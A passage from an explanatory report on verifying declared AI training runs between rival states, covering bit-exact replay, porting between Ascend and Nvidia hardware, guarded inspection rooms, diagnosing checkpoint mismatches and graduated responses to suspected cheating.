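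Xia and colleagues reproduced all 2,100 steps of a separate test bit for bit, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. This required the same type of accelerator and the same software as the original run. They rejected tolerances because a prover can make small changes that stay within a tolerance and add up. American inspectors could copy the hashing and the random draws, but on Nvidia GPUs they would have to replace the exact comparison with a tolerance.

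### Keeping the weights and data secret

Xia and colleagues' auditor sees the model, the checkpoints and the training batches, and Su and colleagues' method does not keep data private during disputes. A customer who supplied the data may not mind, but a state would be very unlikely to give a rival its best model, whose weights can fit on a single hard drive.

Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that both sides secure physically. The inspectors could bring their GPUs to a guarded room at the lab's site. The checkpoints would never leave the building, and the only output would be a verdict in an agreed format. The lab would have to make sure the GPUs couldn't transmit or carry away anything, perhaps by keeping their storage when the inspectors leave. The inspectors would have to make sure nobody tampered with their equipment overnight.

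Nuclear inspections offer a partial model. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency read the logs of monitoring devices on site while the facility's owner supervises. They suggest letting the owner of a data center inspect a random sample of the monitoring equipment for hidden functions. But a GPU cluster is much harder to inspect than a simple sensor, and nobody has built a cluster that two rival states trust.

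Porting makes secrecy harder because the engineers who translate the program will learn and remember the model's design, its training settings and the tricks in its kernels. The lab could keep the code secret by writing the Nvidia version itself, but it could then hide an undeclared change there. The inspectors would therefore need to check the port with automated tools inside the guarded room.

An alarm puts more secrets at risk, because finding its cause takes more information than reaching a pass or fail result. Inspectors could invent an alarm to get that information. The lab could guard against this by running the same port on its own Nvidia GPUs and confirming the mismatch before disclosing anything more.

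### Bug, hardware fault or cheating

A mismatch may come from a mistake in the port, a hardware fault or cheating, and the size of the difference doesn't show which. Xia and colleagues hold each side responsible for what it controls. If the auditor's own system breaks down, the result is inconclusive and doesn't count against the prover. If the prover can't produce a file it committed to, the prover fails the check.

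The same principle could apply to a mismatch. The inspectors should begin by showing that their port passes its controls and that the mismatch appears on a second system too. After that, the lab would have to rerun the interval on its own Ascend cards while the inspectors watch. The declared end checkpoint should stay off those machines until the rerun is over, so that rigged software can't copy it. If the lab trained deterministically, the rerun narrows down the cause:

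| Result of the supervised Ascend rerun | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Matches the declared checkpoint exactly | A mistake in the port, or too narrow a tolerance |
| Differs from the declared checkpoint but is close to the Nvidia replay | A false checkpoint, or a hardware fault during the original run |
| Differs from both | The wrong software version, undeclared randomness or a new fault |

An exact match is strong evidence in the lab's favor, but it would not reveal a hidden function in Huawei's software that ran both times. If the results differed and the inspectors still had doubts, they could trace the mismatch to one operation and emulate that operation on their own machines. This would require a tested Ascend emulator, which does not exist yet.

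If the rerun matches the Nvidia replay instead, the declared checkpoint is wrong, and the lab may blame a hardware fault. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, one that found up to 1 per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found up to 30. At the higher rate, a cluster of 8,192 cards would have one about every 170 days. A lab could believably blame one such error in a long run, but not ten. But other kinds of fault also occur, and some of the faulty machines that Ma and colleagues studied often gave wrong results.

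The lab should therefore have to identify the card it blames and let the inspectors test it. If the card fails again, that supports the lab's account, although a dishonest lab could keep a faulty card on hand to blame. The inspectors could also replay more of the intervals that card worked on.

Some mismatches will remain unexplained. If the audit takes place during the run, the lab could be required to return to the last checkpoint before the mismatch and train again from there. This would take some computing time from an honest lab and remove whatever a dishonest one had gained by cheating in that interval. If the inspectors found the mismatch months later, the lab would have to repeat months of training, which is another reason to draw the intervals for checking during the run.

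Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier respond to ambiguous findings in steps. It would first ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. It could then investigate more closely, for example by sampling more intervals, and later ask for more intrusive access, up to reading the prover's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also propose partial penalties, so that a state can't carry out a large violation as a series of small, ambiguous ones.

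If a test has a 0.5% false-rejection rate, a single alarm justifies at most the mildest of these responses. Several mismatches that persist in a more precise test and a supervised rerun would justify much stronger responses, even if the lab had an innocent explanation for each mismatch.
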